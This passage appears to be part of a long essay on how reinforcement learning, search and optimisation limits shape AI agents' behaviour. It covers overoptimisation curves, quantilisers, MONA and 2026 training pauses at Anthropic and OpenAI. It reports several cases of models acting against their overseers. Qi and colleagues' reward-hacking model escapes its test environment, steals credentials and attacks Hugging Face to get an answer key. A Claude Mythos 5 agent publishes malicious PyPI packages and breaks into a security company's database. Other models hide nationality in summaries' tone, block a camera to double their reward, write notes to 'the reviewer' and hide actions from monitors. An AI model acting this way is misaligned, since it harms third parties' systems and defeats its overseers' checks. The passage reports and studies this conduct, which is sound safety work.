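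Today's language models learn from data and then from rewards, so they test both halves of this account. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that most of the alignment training for Claude 4 consisted of chats without tool use. That was enough for models that people mainly chatted with, but not for tests in which a model acted as an agent. When researchers put a smaller model through a scaled-down version of the training, its rate of harmful behaviour as an agent fell only slightly and soon levelled off. The training rewarded good behaviour but did not cover situations in which the model acted as an agent, which is the kind of failure Millidge's account predicts for an amortised system.

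A second experiment fits his account less well. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models with large-scale RL on 80 real training environments that they knew allowed cheating. Before this, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks in their simulations. Afterwards, it broke out of its simulated test environment, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. The model attacked Hugging Face anyway, after checking that the site appeared to be real.

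Millidge wrote that amortised agents do not aim at reward and only repeat what earned it in the past. But this model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, and it pursued this aim through long series of actions. It seems to have learned an objective from its data, a possibility Millidge allowed for when discussing learned optimisers. Its earlier good habits apparently survived alongside the new aim, since it appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task in hand.

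Developers of such models can't treat the objective and the data as separate problems, because a flawed reward determines which attempts the model learns from, and those attempts can teach it a flawed objective. Testing is also harder, because someone who checked this model only in ordinary conversations would have found little wrong with it.

### Letting a model search before it answers

Best-of-n selection, in which a second model picks the best of n answers, makes a model optimise harder without retraining it. When n is 1, the user gets the model's ordinary behaviour. As n grows, the result depends more on how the second model selects answers.

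Researchers measure how far this moves a system from the original model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new system gives, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely it is to give that answer than the original model was, and then average these logarithms. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For best-of-n the divergence has an exact formula:

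KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the formula by ranking all the answers the model might give by score, so that u is 0 for the worst and 1 for the best. All n sampled answers fall below u with probability uⁿ, so selecting the best one multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of that factor is ln n + (n − 1) × ln u. For the winning answer, ln u averages −1/n, so the logarithm averages ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is the formula.

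For n = 16, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. Selection makes the very best answers 16 times more likely and a median answer about 2,000 times less likely.

The score is only a proxy for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a system raises its proxy score. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges and called its output the gold score. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to predict the gold score from up to 90,000 comparisons, and optimised a language model against each proxy.

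The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score for best-of-n followed this curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

α describes how quickly true quality improves at first, and β how quickly the errors in the proxy take over. Quality peaks when d reaches α ÷ 2β. Gao and colleagues chose the curve from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The table applies it to an invented case in which α is 1 and β is 0.25.

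| Answers per question (n) | KL divergence in nats | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

With these values, a developer who pays for 60,000 answers gets about the same quality as one who pays for four.

Part of the shortfall comes from noise. If a proxy adds random error to true quality, and the two vary by the same amount, about half of any gain in the proxy will come from that error. But under the simplest assumptions about noise, true quality would still rise, though more slowly than the proxy. Because true quality fell instead, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors were of a more harmful kind.

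Larger proxy models and more comparisons reduced the problem, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. RL followed a similar curve but declined more slowly for a given divergence. It also moved much further from the original model to get the same improvement, so divergence is not a fair basis for comparing the two methods. A language model with 6 billion weights did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at almost the same divergence. That is reassuring about size, but these models only wrote answers and could not tamper with the scorer, which the model trained by Qi and colleagues was willing to do.

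Later researchers found the same pattern in methods that use no proxy model and instead adjust a language model directly to make the answers people preferred more likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for RL also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not remove the decline. A developer therefore can't avoid over-optimisation just by leaving out the proxy model, since a model can overfit to the preferences themselves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for how the amount of preference data changes the curve, so developers cannot calculate from their results how much more data a longer search would need.

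How much search is safe depends on how reliably the results are checked. A program that verifies proofs in Lean accepts only valid ones, so someone who wants a proof of a correctly stated theorem can let the search run as long as the budget allows. A model trained to judge business plans makes mistakes, and a longer search is more likely to find plans that it rates too highly.

Where the search happens also affects how easily people can inspect it. They can read every candidate in best-of-n and at least some of a search that a model carries out in writing, but search inside the network is harder to inspect. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had built part of GPT-6 Astra with "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. This method runs information through the same layers repeatedly, which would supply some of the iteration that Millidge said a single forward pass lacks. It saves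 computing power, but safety experts told Fortune that it could make people lose the ability to monitor an agent's reasoning sooner.

### Limiting how hard a system optimises

A maximiser always takes the option with the highest score, so one serious error in the score can decide what it does. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. It also announces a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, for a "quantiliser", a system that optimises only up to a limit.

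A quantiliser needs a base distribution, meaning a source of actions that people already trust, such as the actions a careful employee might take. It ranks those actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to its probability in the base distribution.

Suppose a careful employee is equally likely to choose any of a million plans, one of which would be a disaster. The employee has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the disastrous plan. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser picks at random from the 10,000 best-scoring plans, so if the disastrous plan is among them, the chance of picking it is one in 10,000. A maximiser picks it every time if an error in the score has put it at the top.

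The bound holds for any kind of harm. Write B(a) for the chance that the base distribution produces action a, and Q(a) for the chance that the quantiliser does. The quantiliser drops some actions and scales up the rest to fill the gap. Since it keeps a fraction q of the total probability, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ B(a) ÷ q

Multiply both sides by the harm each action does, which must be zero or more, and add up over all the actions:

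expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution

The bound is unusually strong if the base distribution is safe, because it doesn't require anyone to know which actions are harmful or how the score goes wrong.

The same inequality limits what the system can achieve. If only one of the million plans is brilliant, the quantiliser finds it at most once in 10,000 tries. If 5,000 plans would do the job and all of them score well, it succeeds half the time. Lowering q to 0.001 could make it succeed every time, but the limit on the chance of disaster would rise to one in 1,000. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes q as a setting people can adjust to the risk they will accept, and notes that the idea is still theoretical. A quantiliser suits work that competent people could do on a good day, but is of little use for discoveries they would almost never make.

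Best-of-n gives a similar guarantee. The chance that a disastrous answer appears among n attempts is at most n times the chance that it appears in one, so best-of-100 and a quantiliser with q = 0.01 have the same upper limit on harm. Limiting the KL divergence gives no such guarantee. A model retrained to take a one-in-a-million action one time in ten, but otherwise behave as before, would have a divergence of only about 1.06 nats. Best-of-16 has a larger divergence, 1.84 nats, yet it can raise the probability of that action to at most 16 in a million. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that penalising divergence during RL had much the same effect on true quality as stopping training early.

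Both methods depend on imitation. A pretrained model provides a base distribution of roughly human behaviour, although some of the people it imitates are dishonest. A system that learned everything by RL has only random actions as its base, and even the best 1% of those are useless for running a hospital.

The bound also weakens over a series of steps. Suppose a disaster needs three particular steps, each of which the employee takes once in 100 times, so that all three happen together once in a million times. If a quantiliser with q = 0.01 chooses each step separately, and the score favours the harmful ones, it could take all three every time. To keep the original bound, it would have to choose among whole plans, and developers would need a trusted source of such plans.

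### How far ahead the rewards look

Harm that takes several steps is also the target of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary RL credits an action with everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn that an odd early step pays off later, even if no person understands why. MONA removes that credit and replaces it with an overseer's opinion:

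ordinary RL maximises: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

MONA maximises: reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The overseer judges how useful each step is likely to be in the long run before seeing what happens. The agent can still learn to make long plans if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

In the first of three experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. A language model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how thorough they were. The program's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, but the program then earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones. Ordinary RL adds the two rewards, so it favours trivial tests by 1.9 to 1.5. MONA rewards both kinds equally at the first step, so training doesn't push the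 model towards trivial ones. In the experiment, ordinary RL produced trivial tests and poor programs with high rewards. The MONA model earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made the loan decision from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model learned to signal the nationality through the summary's tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described the ratio of debt to income as very low. For an English teacher with the same figures, it warned that the margin needed careful consideration. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's results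 became much worse, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

The monitor did little to cause this behaviour, even though it looks like a model learning to evade one. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

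In the third experiment, an agent on a simple grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent could earn twice the reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. Agents trained to look several steps ahead learned this trick, but an agent trained to look only one step ahead did not. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but they still found a setting at which it did the task without cheating.

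MONA fails if the approval depends on results. In the loan task, the researchers tried having a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and approving the summary if the decision was right. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy. Scientist AI relies on a similar condition, since its training never rewards an answer for its effects in the world.

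Farquhar and colleagues also point out that MONA does not prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. It does not remove aims that a model acquired elsewhere, either. It can also make good strategies harder to learn. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. An overseer would not have approved the move beforehand, so a MONA agent would have had trouble learning it.

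The reward horizon determines how much of an agent's foresight comes from people and how much from optimisation. Silver and Sutton want agents whose rewards reach months or years ahead, because they hope for discoveries that people would not have approved in advance. Developers who use MONA give up many of those discoveries and avoid the schemes that long-term optimisation can also produce. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because the harm those systems could do was limited. That reason was much weaker by the summer of 2026, when agents in training and testing had broken into real companies' systems.

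### Turning a predictor into an agent

A system that only predicts text can acquire ongoing aims if developers add tools, memory and a loop. Suppose a company asks the explainer what a skilled manager would do next to raise its share price. The explainer answers and stops. Now a programmer builds the following around it:

1. A record holds the task and everything that has happened so far.
2. The explainer reads the record and predicts the manager's next step.
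3. A program with access to email, accounts and a web browser carries out that step.
4. The program adds the result to the record and returns to the second stage.

If a step fails, the record then describes a skilled manager who has met an obstacle, and the most likely continuation is that the manager tries something else. The whole system therefore gets round obstacles as the pursuer does, although no single prediction is aimed at a goal. The system's goal is a sentence in the record, which people can read, change or delete.

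That gives developers some control. Imitation gives them a little more, because a system that imitates managers copies people who mostly do not commit crimes to raise a share price. Both protections weaken with use. As the record grows, it may describe situations unlike any in the training data. Developers also usually train the combined system on whether it completes its tasks, which builds persistence into the weights, where nobody can delete it. The record also gives a learned optimiser more room to form across many passes, a possibility Millidge raised.

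Developers have strong reasons to build the loop. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi argues that people will give a goal to any system that lacks one, and will stop keeping humans involved once humans no longer contribute. He thinks competition will make this hard to resist.

An incident at Anthropic shows how many intermediate aims a single task can generate. The company gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required finding a hidden piece of text. It told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access. The model decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library for the programming language Python. It needed an email address to register there and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email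 service that PyPI had not blocked. It published three versions of the package, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic found no evidence that the model had any goal beyond the exercise. Its aims came from the task, the tools and many hours of attempts. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, so researchers restarted the run from various points and edited the record to make this less plausible. The model then acknowledged more risk of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous. This looks more like pursuing a result than a habit misfiring, although the exercise had told the model to attack something.

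In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Tools, memory and a loop therefore do not determine on their own how dangerous a system is. Training can greatly change this, but 30% is still high for a system with internet access.

### How much reinforcement learning to use

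RL makes models more reliable over long chains of reasoning, and it can improve their conduct as well as damage it. Anthropic found that adding more RL environments designed to teach good behaviour made a model less likely to explain away inconvenient evidence. RL is dangerous when its environments reward cheating, and the more environments developers build, the harder it is to check them all.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's setbacks with this. In February 2026 it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. By the spring the company was producing environments faster than it could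 check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it froze all changes for about a month, and it flagged over 10% of its environments for cheating, broken tasks or other faults.

Both companies paused some RL after the July incidents. OpenAI described its decisions in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI on how that pause ended.

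| Company | What it paused in 2026 | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to all its production RL environments, for about a month from April | Each repaired environment had to pass a new review |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, for several weeks in the summer | A monitor that detects attempts to escape; manual review for some environments |
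| OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run, until 28 August | Smaller test runs, more evidence of alignment and new security requirements |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its most advanced models, for 11 days until 1 October | Repairs to flaws that its own agents found when told to try to escape |

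OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the run. Some runs were still on hold when each company published its account.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but Axios added that nothing guaranteed that either company would give itself enough time. The pauses were short, and the companies set their own conditions and judged whether they had met them. In October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found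 a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

Most of the conditions concern containment, which limits the harm a model can do regardless of its motives. Only some change what the model learns. Anthropic's April review did so by repairing the rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September include similar steps. The guidelines call for developers to clean up the training tasks, penalise attempts to exploit them, and hide a model's reasoning from the automatic graders so that the model does not learn to write reasoning that scores well.

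Fortune (2026) reported that both companies saw their RL environments as a source of the problem. The experiment by Qi and colleagues is the best evidence for this, since the same model did not attack anything before the faulty training. But all 80 environments in the experiment allowed cheating, a far higher proportion than Anthropic found in its normal training, so the result shows what neglect could lead to rather than what usually happens.

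Other researchers have had trouble producing the effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to teach cheating through RL to open models with 8 and 14 billion weights. The models learned it very slowly or not at all, unless the researchers told them to look for ways to cheat. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports models that cheated without becoming severely misaligned in other ways. It also summarises an earlier Anthropic experiment in which wider misalignment did appear, but more varied safety training reduced it. Small models may be too weak to find the cheats that large ones find, in which case the problem would grow as models improve.

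OpenAI's recent models have not consistently behaved worse as they became stronger, although Byrnes's exchange rate between competence and trustworthiness suggests they should. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI. The company credits changes ranging from pretraining to more careful grading during RL. Its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse again. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI withheld the model because it was less honest about its actions and went beyond what users had authorised. The company hoped to put the same base model through further RL, which suggests that it blamed the later training more than the pretraining.

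The amount of reinforcement learning alone is a poor guide to risk. Doubling it on well-checked mathematics problems may add little danger, while a small amount on tasks that reward breaking into computer systems could add a great deal. Checking is easiest when a program can verify the whole result, but companies most want agents to do long, open-ended jobs, which are the hardest to check.

By November OpenAI had adopted a stricter rule. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the responsible approach, for now, is to train frontier models without live internet access. This suits mathematics and programming, which developers can reproduce inside a closed system, but it conflicts with Silver and Sutton's plan for agents that learn from the real world.
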